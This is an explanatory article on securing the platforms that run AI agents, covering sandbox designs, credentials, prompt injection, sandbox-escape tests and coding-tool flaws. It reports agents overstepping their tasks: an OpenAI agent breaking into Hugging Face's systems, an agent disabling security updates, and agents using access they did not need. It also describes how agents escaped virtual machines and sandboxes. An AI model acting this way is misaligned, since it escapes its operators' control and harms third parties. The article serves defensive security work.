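# Security and reliability of the platforms that run AI agents and AI-built applications

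## What these platforms consist of and what can go wrong on them

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, open web pages and call the programming interfaces of other services. People use agents for office work and for writing software, and some of that software belongs to people who have never read the code and could not judge it. An AI-built application is one whose code comes mostly from an AI system. The platform is the infrastructure that runs agents and applications, and it consists of hosting, sandboxes, credentials, permission checks and orchestration software. It largely determines how much harm an agent can do when something goes wrong.

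Researchers at Google, Nvidia and several US universities argue in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that a platform should treat the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary program, as something that may misbehave and whose requests other software must check. Training can make a model harder to fool, but in their view the important limits have to hold even when the training fails. Similarly, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom say in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that the privileges an organisation gives an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce.

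### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a small physiotherapy practice already has an AI-built application and a database of patients. The owner types a request to add a page where patients can book appointments.

The owner's request goes to the orchestration layer, the software that starts agents, connects them to tools and keeps track of their work. This layer sends the request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model replies with a proposed action, such as opening a file. The orchestration layer carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this loop of repeated tool calls. The loop isn't guaranteed to end on its own, so orchestration software usually caps the number of steps, the spending and the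 running time (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026, *Externalization in LLM Agents*).

When an agent runs code it has written, it does so in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can read, change and contact. The sandbox runs on a host, which is a machine and its operating system. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, disks and network connections. An ordinary program can open a file or a connection only by making a request to the kernel, known as a system call. A sandbox can therefore limit a program by restricting its system calls, but a flaw in how the kernel handles those calls can let the program escape. Types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel they expose to the code inside.

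The booking page has to store appointments, so the agent needs access to the database. This requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a service. Every credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits. One credential might only allow reading the list of opening hours, while another might allow deleting every patient record. A database generally accepts a valid credential from whoever presents it, so it matters where the credential is stored. If it is inside the sandbox, any program running there may be able to use it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for access that an agent picks up from its surroundings in this way, whether or not the task calls for it. To address this, Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a commercial service that keeps credentials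 outside the sandbox, runs the orchestration software separately from it, and logs every model call, tool call and result.

Next the agent proposes to add an appointments table to the live database. A permission check compares the proposal with a set of rules and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. Zhou and colleagues found that platforms typically set such rules at several levels, with organisation-wide limits that no single project can override. The check offers little protection if the agent can reach the same data another way. For example, an agent that has the database password can connect directly and bypass the check.

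Finally, a hosting service publishes the page and runs it for visitors. The database then needs rules for patients as well as for the agent, including row-level security, which controls who may read or change each record. The practice is also now one of many tenants, or customers sharing the same platform, and another firm's application may be running on the same machine.

A component's blast radius is everything that can be damaged or exposed if that component fails or an attacker takes it over. In this example, the blast radius varies greatly between layers. A sandbox with no credentials or network access puts little more than the draft page at risk. A database credential with full scope puts every patient record at risk. A failure in the orchestration layer can damage every service it connects to, and a flaw in the host's kernel may expose all the tenants on that machine.

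### Security, reliability and safety

Security is the ability to resist an adversary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard 2004 reference by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, divides it into confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure), integrity (no unauthorised alteration) and availability for authorised use. A stranger who downloads the practice's patient list has breached its security.

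The same taxonomy defines reliability as continuity of correct service and availability as readiness to provide it. If the booking page crashes every Monday morning because everyone tries to book at once, the practice has a reliability problem without any attack. Safety concerns harm from any cause, and Avižienis and colleagues define it as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their environment. If the new page drops the field where patients report a heart condition, and a therapist then harms a patient by giving them the wrong exercises, that is a safety failure even though the page stayed online and no data leaked.

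Engineers have to reason differently about rare failures when a system has an adversary. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* says that reliability engineers mostly face events without hostile intent, such as hardware faults, surges of users, or fishing vessels cutting undersea cables. Attackers choose their actions to harm the system. A filter that blocks 99% of forbidden requests might be good enough against random errors, but it is weak against an attacker because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, the attacker can search for the remaining 1%.

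Security and reliability can also conflict. *Reliability, security, and AI risk*, a set of notes on the Google book, gives the example of an electronic door lock in a power cut. The lock can open so that people can get out, or stay shut so that a burglar can't get in by cutting the power. Similarly, when a platform's permission service stops responding, the platform can either block every action, which leaves the practice without bookings, or let actions through unchecked.

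### Five sources of trouble

Hostile code is the oldest of the problems. To build the booking page, the agent may install a calendar package from a public collection, and someone may have tampered with that package. ASD's ACSC warns of attackers who publish malicious tools under names close to those of legitimate ones. The model's good behaviour doesn't help once the package runs, because the package acts independently of the model. The sandbox is the main protection. Limits on outbound access (the network destinations that code in the sandbox can reach) make it harder for the package to send anything out, and the package cannot steal credentials that the platform has kept out of its reach.

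In a prompt injection, an agent reads some material and mistakes text in it for instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can rule out SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

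Filtering out every outside instruction would not work either, because an agent that reads the manual for a calendar service has to follow what it says about using the service. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the difference between a useful new instruction and a harmful one lies in where it came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor means of establishing where an instruction came from. The practical response is to limit what a misled agent can do. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading messages from patients, for example, should be able to do no more than a patient could. Credential scopes and permission checks can enforce this limit. A sandbox helps less, because following an injected instruction often takes only something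 the agent is already able to do, such as sending an email.

An agent can do damage without an attacker. It may misread an ambiguous request, or run a clean-up on the live database believing it to be a test copy. Goel ran a small experiment that helps separate an agent's own overreach from the effect of an attack. An agent built on GPT-5.1, since replaced by newer models, went through four scenarios ten times each without protections. In one scenario, which involved no attacker, the task required only reading and writing files, but the agent used the more powerful command shell in 40% of runs. When a project file contained planted instructions, the agent acted beyond its task in 90% of runs. Ten runs per scenario of one agent in a purpose-built setting are too few to show how often this happens in real use, but they do show that an agent will sometimes use access it doesn't need if that access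 is available. The useful protections against honest mistakes are narrow credentials, a permission check before any irreversible action, and backups at the hosting service. A sandbox will not stop a deletion that the agent sends to the real database with a valid credential.

An agent may also exceed its task to reach its goal. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. In a more serious case at OpenAI in 2026, agents got around network restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, no external attacker directed the agents. Such an agent may try one route after another, as an intruder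 would, so the sandbox, the limits on outbound access and any shared service the agent can reach have to withstand deliberate probing.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the platform in the OpenAI case had identifiable gaps that well-known principles would have closed, which seems right about that incident. The paper makes this argument in response to people who conclude from such incidents that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently capable agent. It is harder to say whether anyone can build a large, general-purpose platform without such gaps, and the paper acknowledges that doing so is difficult.

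The remaining threat comes from other tenants on the platform. A hostile tenant may rent space to attack the others, and an innocent tenant with a badly protected application can give an attacker a foothold. ASD's ACSC describes how weak separation between environments lets an intruder move from one to the next. The physiotherapist can do almost nothing about this and depends on the platform's operator, who has to isolate tenants from one another on the host, separate their data at the hosting service and issue credentials that work for one tenant only.

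A platform often cannot determine which of these causes led to an action. The command to delete the patient table looks the same whether it comes from a malicious package, a planted instruction or a misunderstanding. This is a good reason to set limits on actions first and investigate their causes later.

### Four design principles

The ideas behind such limits date back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for computers that many people used at once, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They assumed that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and wanted designs that made the flaws fewer and less serious. Their principles still guide work on agents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends two of them, least privilege and complete mediation, alongside layered defences. Four of the eight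 principles matter most for these platforms.

Least privilege means that every program and every user gets only the access the job requires. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to post a comment on one issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and have no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

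Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it, so the new appointments table would be closed to everyone until somebody wrote a rule opening it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake in such a system usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed. (The terminology is a trap. A "fail-safe" door lock opens when it fails; a fail-safe default in this sense keeps the door shut.)

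Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object, even if the same access passed an earlier check. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that relies on approvals stored at start-up. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's components can use those approvals to reach sensitive account functions.

Separation of privilege means that an important action requires two keys held by different parties, as opening a bank's safe-deposit box does. For example, the agent could prepare a change to the live patient database, but only the owner would have the credential to apply it.

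Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and least privilege is especially hard to apply to agents. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's task depends on what its user asks for next. If the user who wanted a comment on the GitLab issue then asks for a summary of it, the right set of permissions changes. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the platform has to work out the new set when the agent may already hold untrusted text from the page it has just read.

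## Separating an agent's code from the machine it runs on

Sandboxes differ in which kernel handles the system calls that an agent's code makes. In a container, the host's kernel handles them. Google's gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that imitates a kernel and handles most of the calls itself. A microVM runs the agent's code on a second, complete kernel inside a small virtual machine.

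One company may use different designs for different products. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, says that Anthropic's chat service claude.ai uses gVisor. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, originally ran in a full virtual machine because its users are less likely to be able to judge whether a command is safe.

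Suppose the agent building the physiotherapy practice's booking page writes a short script that reads the opening hours from hours.csv.

### In a container

The script makes a system call to open hours.csv, and the processor switches from the script to the host's kernel. The kernel first checks the call against the system-call filter, a list of permitted calls that the platform attached when it started the container. A call that isn't on the list fails immediately. Any useful filter permits opening files, so the kernel goes on to look for the file.

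Where the kernel looks for hours.csv depends on namespaces. A namespace is a private version of something that programs on a machine normally share, such as the directory tree, the list of running processes or the network connections. The kernel looks up the script's path in the container's own directory tree, which doesn't include the host's other files. It checks the permissions on hours.csv and returns a number that the script can use to read the contents. Control groups cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that the container may use, without hiding anything from it. These caps keep a runaway script from using up resources that other programs on the machine need.

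The same kernel enforces these restrictions for every container on the host. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw through any call the filter permits can get past all of them and reach the other containers. The container runtime, the program that sets up the restrictions, is another weak point. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) reports that runc, the most common runtime, had four published flaws in the two years to May 2026, all of which could let code out of the container. Three of the four involved the way runc attaches special kernel directories to the container, which had already caused at least three earlier flaws.

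Containers are popular because they start quickly, use little memory and run nearly all Linux software unchanged. Starting one means starting a process, with no second kernel to boot or keep in memory. Software runs unchanged because it uses a real Linux kernel. Supporting such a wide range of software also makes it hard to keep the system-call filter strict. In a recent version of Docker, the best-known container software, the default filter permits 361 system calls unconditionally.

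### Under gVisor

The script makes the same system call, but gVisor intercepts it through a component called Sentry, an ordinary program on the host that behaves like a Linux kernel towards the code in the sandbox. Sentry keeps its own records of files, processes and memory, and uses them to find hours.csv and check whether the script may open it. It needs the host's kernel only for things it can't produce itself, such as the data on the disk, and it requests these through a much shorter list of system calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 in the filter around Sentry.

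A program under gVisor therefore can't reach most flaws in the host's kernel. If Linux mishandles an unusual type of network connection, for example, the program can't exploit the flaw, because Sentry handles the request with its own code or rejects it. Sentry can have flaws too. An attacker who exploits one gains control of Sentry and everything in that sandbox, but generally needs a second flaw, in the part of the host's kernel that those 84 calls reach, to get further. The public record is consistent with this. Of gVisor's three published flaws in the same two years, two leaked information about the host and one had effects only inside the sandbox. The only published escape dates from 2018.

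The main drawback is compatibility. Sentry reimplements only part of Linux, so programs that depend on io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing, or userfaultfd, a memory-management feature, run into errors. System calls are also slower because each one goes through another program. This slows software that constantly opens small files more than software that mostly does arithmetic. Sentry also uses some memory in every sandbox, though there is no guest kernel to boot.

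### In a microVM

The software inside a virtual machine, including its kernel, is called the guest. When the script asks to open hours.csv, the guest's kernel finds the file and checks its permissions, just as the kernel of a separate computer would. It then requests the contents from a simulated disk, which it treats as a real one. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, handles the request by reading the matching part of a large disk-image file and passing the data back. The host's kernel handles only a read from the disk-image file and has no information about hours.csv.

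Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, is a monitor of this kind that imitates very few devices. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel controls the whole virtual machine, including any data or credentials in it, but not the host. An attacker who exploits a flaw in Firecracker itself controls the Firecracker process, which a filter limits to 55 system calls.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs and argues for it on the grounds that the agent can't reach the host's kernel without first breaking out through the monitor. This is mostly true, except that the guest's activity constantly reaches the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines (KVM on Linux), which the monitor depends on. A flaw in that part can let an attacker move from the guest into the host's kernel.

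A microVM has to boot a kernel, but this can be quick. Amazon's engineers reported in their 2020 paper on Firecracker that a microVM with a minimal kernel starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds, and that the monitor adds less than 5 megabytes to the memory the guest itself needs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that e2b, a commercial sandbox built on Firecracker, gave each guest about half a gigabyte by default, while another microVM product gave each about 19 gigabytes. Ordinary Linux programs run normally in the guest, but software that needs special hardware may not work because the monitor emulates only a few devices.

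Inconvenience is another drawback of sandboxing. In an informal online survey by Prasakis, 68 of the 80 respondents used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those 68 ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community and a university course, and treats the result as anecdotal.

### Five products on one machine

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison of five sandbox products gives reason to be careful about ranking containers weakest and microVMs strongest, as the designs suggest. They tested the products on a single Linux server with default sandbox settings. They distinguish the product, which a customer installs, from its engine, the software that does the isolating, such as Firecracker. Their six measures were how much of the host the sandbox exposes, what information about the host leaks in, what extra protections an operator can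 add, the engine's published flaws, how quickly the product adopts patches, and what automated testing the engine's developers do in public.

| Product | Engine and class | Kinds of system call reaching the host | Risky kernel features reachable, out of 14 | Leaks about the host, in 28 checks | Published engine flaws in two years (escapes or possible escapes) | Engine version in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
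| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor, microVM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | unchanged for over 471 days |
| e2b | Firecracker, microVM | 13 | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted |
| microsandbox | libkrun, microVM | 25 | 11 | 0 | 0 | updated every 1 to 3 months |
| gVisor | gVisor, user-space kernel | 41 | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | current |
| Daytona | runc, container | 62 | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | current if installed as documented |

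The researchers repeatedly ran the heavier of their two workloads, a Python program that loads two data-analysis libraries, and counted how many different system calls the engine made to the host's kernel. As expected, the microVMs made the fewest kinds of call, at 8 to 25, followed by gVisor with 41 and the container with 62.

An attacker can also try calls that a data-analysis program never makes, so the researchers checked 14 kernel features, each involved in a family of past attacks on Linux or on containers. The order changes on this measure, with gVisor exposing the fewest features, 5, and the microVM product arrakis exposing the most, 12, one more than the container. One reason is that arrakis lets ordinary programs in the guest use KVM, so they could start their own virtual machines. The researchers said they would notify the developers.

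An attacker who can reach a feature may not be able to exploit it. In a microVM, the guest's own kernel often handles the request, so a successful attack may compromise only the guest. In a container, the same attack would hit the host's kernel directly. The 11 features reachable in Daytona are therefore probably more dangerous than the 11 in microsandbox.

The leaks depend more closely on each sandbox's design. From inside Daytona, a program could read details of the host including its kernel version and disk serial numbers. The kernel version helps an attacker narrow down which known flaws to try. gVisor exposed the host's total memory and hardware model, and arrakis exposed the name of the host's processor.

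### Why the class doesn't settle the matter

Some of Daytona's poor results come from the product rather than from containers in general. It started every container in Docker's "privileged" mode, which switches off the default system-call filter and several other protections. The researchers looked for seven standard Linux protections. runc supports all seven, but an operator could not add five of them to Daytona without changing its source code, and privileged mode was the reason for four of those five. A container with Docker's normal defaults would very likely have done better than Daytona did in the table. Daytona may also have changed since. Prasakis lists it as using both containers and microVMs, and notes that its developers moved the code into private repositories in June 2026.

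The three microVM products differ considerably in how much of their engines they filter. e2b inherits Firecracker's strict filter on every thread of the process. microsandbox has no filter around its engine and leaves the operator to add one. Cloud Hypervisor, the engine under arrakis, filters 32 of its 33 threads.

A filter limits how much code an attacker can reach, but the remaining code may still be faulty. Firecracker had the tightest filter that Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured, yet its two published flaws from the period were both of a kind that can let an attacker cross into the host. One was in the code that imitates a device, and the other in the helper program that is supposed to confine Firecracker. Nobody had published a complete attack using the first, but the researchers had to drop their earlier statement that Firecracker had no known escape.

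### Patches that don't arrive

Patch delay is the time the engine's developers take to fix a flaw plus the time the product takes to adopt the fixed version. In this study, the first part was almost zero when measured from the public announcement. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor nearly always released the fix on the day they announced the flaw. They kept the flaw private until the fix was ready, so the release dates are little guide to how fast they work. gVisor's developers tend to release a fix first and announce the flaw much later. For its four most recent flaws the gap was between 165 and 458 days, so anyone using the latest release was protected long before the public knew about the flaw.

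The second part varied widely. The gVisor product had no delay, because it is the engine. arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for over 471 days, while the engine's developers put out 12 newer releases. That figure is the version's age, not the time customers were exposed to a known flaw. Two of the missed releases fixed serious flaws. By the time of the study, one fix had been available for at least 90 days and the other, for a possible escape, for at least 7. e2b's self-hosted edition had kept one version of Firecracker for 399 days and had gone without the fix for a possible escape for at least 44. Outsiders can't tell which version e2b runs in its own cloud.

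How a customer installs a product can matter as much as the product itself. Customers who follow Daytona's instructions get runc from Docker, with all the fixes. The version in Ubuntu 24.04's standard package archive lacks the fixes for three escapes from November 2025, because Ubuntu's maintainers judged the changes "too intrusive" to carry over.

The product with the weakest isolation was up to date, while two with a stronger design were not. A customer choosing between them would benefit from asking how the vendor handles updates before asking which class of engine it uses.

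### Zero published flaws

libkrun, the engine under microsandbox, had no published flaws at all, which looks like the best result in the table. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it out of their ranking for that measure. A count of zero could mean that there are no flaws, that nobody has looked hard, or that the developers fixed flaws without announcing them. They think the second is the most likely, because they also found no sign of public fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail, and no academic study of the engine.

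At the other extreme, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years. It is a far larger program, and a great many people and machines continuously search it for flaws. gVisor's developers also run a continuous fuzzer and publish the results. Firecracker's public code has no fuzzer, although Amazon may well run one internally.

Cloud Hypervisor shows why tests need to be run as well as written. Its developers had written 18 fuzzing programs, including one for the virtual disk, but their automated checks only confirmed that the programs compiled and never ran them. A security auditor from Qubes OS, an operating system built around virtual machines, then found a serious flaw in the virtual disk by hand. Running the fuzzer might have revealed it earlier.

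### What the comparison leaves out

The study assumes one organisation that runs untrusted code on its own servers. It excludes hostile co-tenants, so it doesn't show whether another customer of the same hosting service could get at the physiotherapy practice's data. It also excludes the control plane, the software that creates and configures sandboxes. An intruder who got into that software might not need to escape from a sandbox.

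The third exclusion is side channels, which are leaks through shared hardware, such as when one program infers another's data from small differences in timing. They matter mainly when strangers share a processor, and virtual machines don't necessarily stop them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite work by Weissman and colleagues, who found a variant of one processor attack that leaked data between Firecracker microVMs but did not work on the same hardware without the microVMs.

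The researchers attempted no escapes, and they inferred from source code, without testing, that operators could add certain protections. They decline to rank the products overall. On resistance to escape alone, gVisor is the only product that meets their standard without reservations, and Daytona is the only one that fails. The standard partly depends on the number of published escapes, so the verdict shares the weakness of counting known flaws. It is a reasonable guide to which products have obvious gaps, but it doesn't show how well any of them would withstand a determined attacker. An experiment that summer tried to find this out for ordinary virtual machines.

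### A virtual machine against a capable agent

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes an August 2026 test in which an engineer at the security company asked an OpenAI cybersecurity model, GPT 5.6-Cyber, to break out of a virtual machine and read a file on the host. The machine used QEMU, a general-purpose virtual machine monitor that can imitate a wide range of hardware, and the host ran an older release of Debian Linux. The test had three rounds, and the engineer updated the software between them.

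After about an hour, the agent froze the host with an attack it had built on a flaw in the host's kernel that had become public a few weeks earlier. Trail of Bits counts this as an escape, but the agent never got out, so "near miss" is more accurate. The engineer was confident that the agent would have escaped with more work.

With the host's kernel updated, the agent escaped through weaknesses in a library the engineer had never heard of, which gives virtual machines their network connection. Debian was still distributing an old version with one publicly known flaw and another bug that the library's developers had since fixed without labelling it a security problem.

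For the last round, the engineer built the newest QEMU and network library from source and left out every unneeded feature. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours, abandoned several approaches, and escaped again. It used three previously unknown flaws and a fourth that Linux's developers had already fixed. Debian had not yet adopted that fix, again because nobody had marked it as a security fix. When the report came out, the new flaw in Linux had been fixed, but those in QEMU and the network library had not.

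Patch delay contributed to every round, so the version ages in the product comparison matter more. A maintainer who applies only the changes labelled as security fixes will miss some that matter, and the agent could find those by reading the source code. In the last round, updating promptly would not have been enough on its own, because three flaws were unknown.

The conditions favoured the agent in some ways. The engineer had told it to escape, so the test measured its ability to do so, not how often an agent would try unprompted. The agent also ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there. The engineer chose this setup because crashes seemed likely, and accepted the risk of cheating because a finished attack could be audited for it. The agent's work could therefore survive crashes that would have cut off an agent inside the virtual machine, and a person was available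 to restart the computer. An agent on the host can probably also learn more about the host's software than one inside the guest. The engineer had also turned off the kernel's protections against processor side channels, but this probably made little difference, since the agent tried to exploit it and found the method too unreliable.

The security writer Bruce Schneier introduced these findings with the words "It won't work" (Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*), which is fair for an off-the-shelf virtual machine but too broad for virtual machines in general. When the engineer repeated the exercise with Firecracker, the agent froze the host through kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. Trail of Bits allows that it might have escaped with more time. Freezing the host is still a serious failure on a shared platform, because every customer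 on the machine loses service.

The result supports the idea behind microVMs, which is to expose as little of the host's software to the guest as possible. Even a virtual display adds code that an attacker can use. Besides choosing a smaller virtual machine monitor, Trail of Bits recommends fast updates, narrow access to networks and credentials, active monitoring, a time limit on each agent, and a fresh environment for each job. The time limit follows from the last round, in which the agent needed half a day.

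### Claude Cowork and the shared files

An agent can reach the host's files without defeating the virtual machine monitor. On 23 July 2026, researchers at the security firm Accomplish AI published a demonstration in which Claude Cowork, running on a Mac, read and changed files far outside the one folder they had connected to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that no permission prompt appeared and that the reachable files included keys and cloud credentials.

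The escape depended on two conditions. First, a known flaw in the guest's Linux kernel let an ordinary user inside the virtual machine become its administrator. Linux's developers had patched the flaw in mid-June, according to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*, but the guest that the researchers tested was still vulnerable. Second, Cowork shared the Mac's file system with the guest, with write access. Only the guest's administrator was supposed to be able to use this shared file system. Once the agent became administrator, it could access whatever the logged-in Mac user could.

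A virtual machine is meant to contain a flaw in the guest's kernel, and without the shared file system this flaw would have exposed only the guest and the connected folder. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026), an analysis from a security vendor, calls the broad sharing the most consequential condition in the case. This sharing also doesn't match the design Anthropic has described for the original Cowork, which, in InfoQ's summary, mounted only a selected workspace from the host. The accounts don't explain the difference. Sharing more than necessary is tempting, though, because an office agent is of little use without its user's documents, and Prasakis found that people consider moving files in and out of a sandbox a nuisance.

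The researchers estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been running Cowork locally and were potentially exposed. SOCRadar found no confirmed case of anyone using the method maliciously, and the researchers did not establish whether it works on Windows.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no dedicated fix. The next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default, which removes the user's computer from the attack path the researchers used. According to Anthropic's help pages, people with its newer interface can't run tasks locally at all. For people who still work locally, SOCRadar advises updating the guest's kernel, sharing only the folders the user has connected, as read-only where possible, and replacing any credentials that a vulnerable session might have touched. Narrower sharing is the most durable of these measures, because it would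 also limit the damage from the next kernel flaw.

A separate flaw worked in the opposite direction, letting malicious code on the Mac get into the virtual machine. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Cowork checked that its virtual disk was present and had the right version label, but not whether anyone had altered the contents. A malicious program already running under the user's account could add code to the disk that would run each time the virtual machine started and could access the shared folders. The security company Rapid7 (2026) lists upgrading Claude Desktop to a version later than 1.2278.0 as the fix.

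Some of what Cowork does happens outside the virtual machine, which therefore can't restrict it. To improve reliability, Anthropic moved the loop that runs the agent onto the host and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. Anthropic explains that the application's own permission rules now control which connected files the agent can read and write, while the virtual machine confines shell commands and the code that Claude writes. The security company Pluto Security points out that the agent also works outside the virtual machine, on the real desktop, when it operates the user's mouse and keyboard. Cloud sessions can do this too, and can open local files, whenever the desktop app is running and connected.

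## Files and local services that carry an agent's effects past its sandbox

A sandbox limits what an agent's own process can do, but not what other programs later do with the files the agent wrote, or what a program outside the sandbox does at the agent's request.

Suppose the physiotherapy practice hires a developer to finish the booking page, and the developer's agent is allowed to write only in the project folder. The developer's code editor runs outside the sandbox. When someone opens the project, the editor reads settings from that folder, and some settings list commands for the editor to run. If a prompt injection gets the agent to write such a setting, the editor runs the command with the developer's full access to the computer, even though the agent wrote only inside the project folder.

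Editors work this way because developers find it convenient. Project files have long contained instructions for building, testing and starting software, and a person normally wrote or at least looked at them. Now an agent may write these files just after reading text from strangers.

### Pillar's seven findings

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarises a July series by the security company Pillar Security on the coding tools Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, a trusted program outside the sandbox did the damage, so the agent didn't have to break its sandbox.

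| Product | What went wrong | Class of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The sandbox's rules left some operating-system features open | Incomplete block list | Google: valid, but hard to exploit |
| Antigravity | The editor ran tasks from settings the agent wrote | Settings that act as code | Google: valid, but hard to exploit |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from another settings file | Settings that act as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
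| Cursor | The editor's Git extension obeyed settings the agent wrote | Settings that act as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | An editor extension ran a program the agent had replaced | Settings that act as code | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Codex | A supposedly read-only command could change files | Command trusted by name | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker's background service | Privileged local service | Three different answers |

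Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, reports that the three teams disagreed about the Docker finding, though some news coverage described it as fixed. Cursor's developers rated its severity high and fixed it. OpenAI's reviewers agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as "informational" because it depended on the user's configuration. They said that Codex's current permission system blocks local services like Docker unless the user allows them. Gemini CLI's developers said their documentation already described the risk.

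Pillar sells a product that watches for programs outside the sandbox that run what an agent wrote, so it gains if customers conclude that sandboxes aren't enough. In November 2026 it announced that another company, Vanta, would acquire it. But public vulnerability records confirm three of the Cursor cases. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* covers the Docker service, Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73217* covers the replaced program, and *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, covers one of the settings files. Most of Cursor's fixes came in version 3.0, which The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) dates to 2 April, more than three months before the series appeared. That version also fixed two sandbox flaws found by a different company, Cato AI Labs.

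*Bad Vibes*, a Black Hat conference talk by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes much the same problems on a larger scale. They say they had made at least 81 reports to the makers of coding agents when they stopped counting. Their summaries list 26 reports about commands, 43 about access to files and 13 about sandboxes. The file group includes project settings that act as code, as in Pillar's series, but local services have no separate group. Most large vendors fixed the flaws quickly but were slow to give them CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public catalogue of software flaws. Only 18 have one so far, including some not yet public. A short public record is therefore poor evidence that a coding agent is safe, as it was for the sandbox engine with no published flaws.

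### How a typical sandbox did in a test

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) scripted 74 attacks on a coding agent, assuming that a prompt injection had already succeeded completely. Eight of the attacks left a file for a program outside the sandbox to use later. A list of permitted commands combined with a sandbox like those in commercial agents stopped 18 of the 74 attacks, but none of these eight.

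Commey's own design did far better. The agent can't open project files, run programs or use the network itself, and has to ask a separate program called a broker. Because a file's name can point to a different file, the broker works out which file or program a request would affect before deciding. It stopped 58 of 74 attacks and held 14 for a person to review. The other two disguised a secret and sent it to a permitted address. Of the eight planted files, the broker stopped three and held five.

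The test used one small Python project and an imitation of commercial sandboxes. Commey designed both the defence and the attacks, and an independent tester might well have found more gaps. While building the defence, Commey found eight gaps in its design, including seven of the kind it was meant to prevent.

### Four design rules

A block list permits everything except the actions on it, so its author has to think of every dangerous feature in an operating system. Cohen and colleagues instead recommend fail-safe defaults, where the sandbox blocks whatever its rules don't allow. This works well for the operating system, since an agent needs few of its features, but less well inside the project folder, where the agent has to be able to write almost anything. Designers therefore use lists of protected files there, and those lists have gaps too. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records that Cursor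 2.5 fixed a flaw that let an agent write Git settings containing commands. Version 3.0.0 then closed another route to the same result. Even Commey's design lets the agent write any project file that no rule mentions.

Pillar's rule for settings that act as code requires explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that makes another program run something. Editors should also stop automatically running programs they find in a project. Someone still has to identify which files need approval. Commey's rules look for the files that cause a tool to treat a folder as runnable, because the folder can have any name. The rules don't cover a tool with an unfamiliar kind of settings until someone adds a rule for it.

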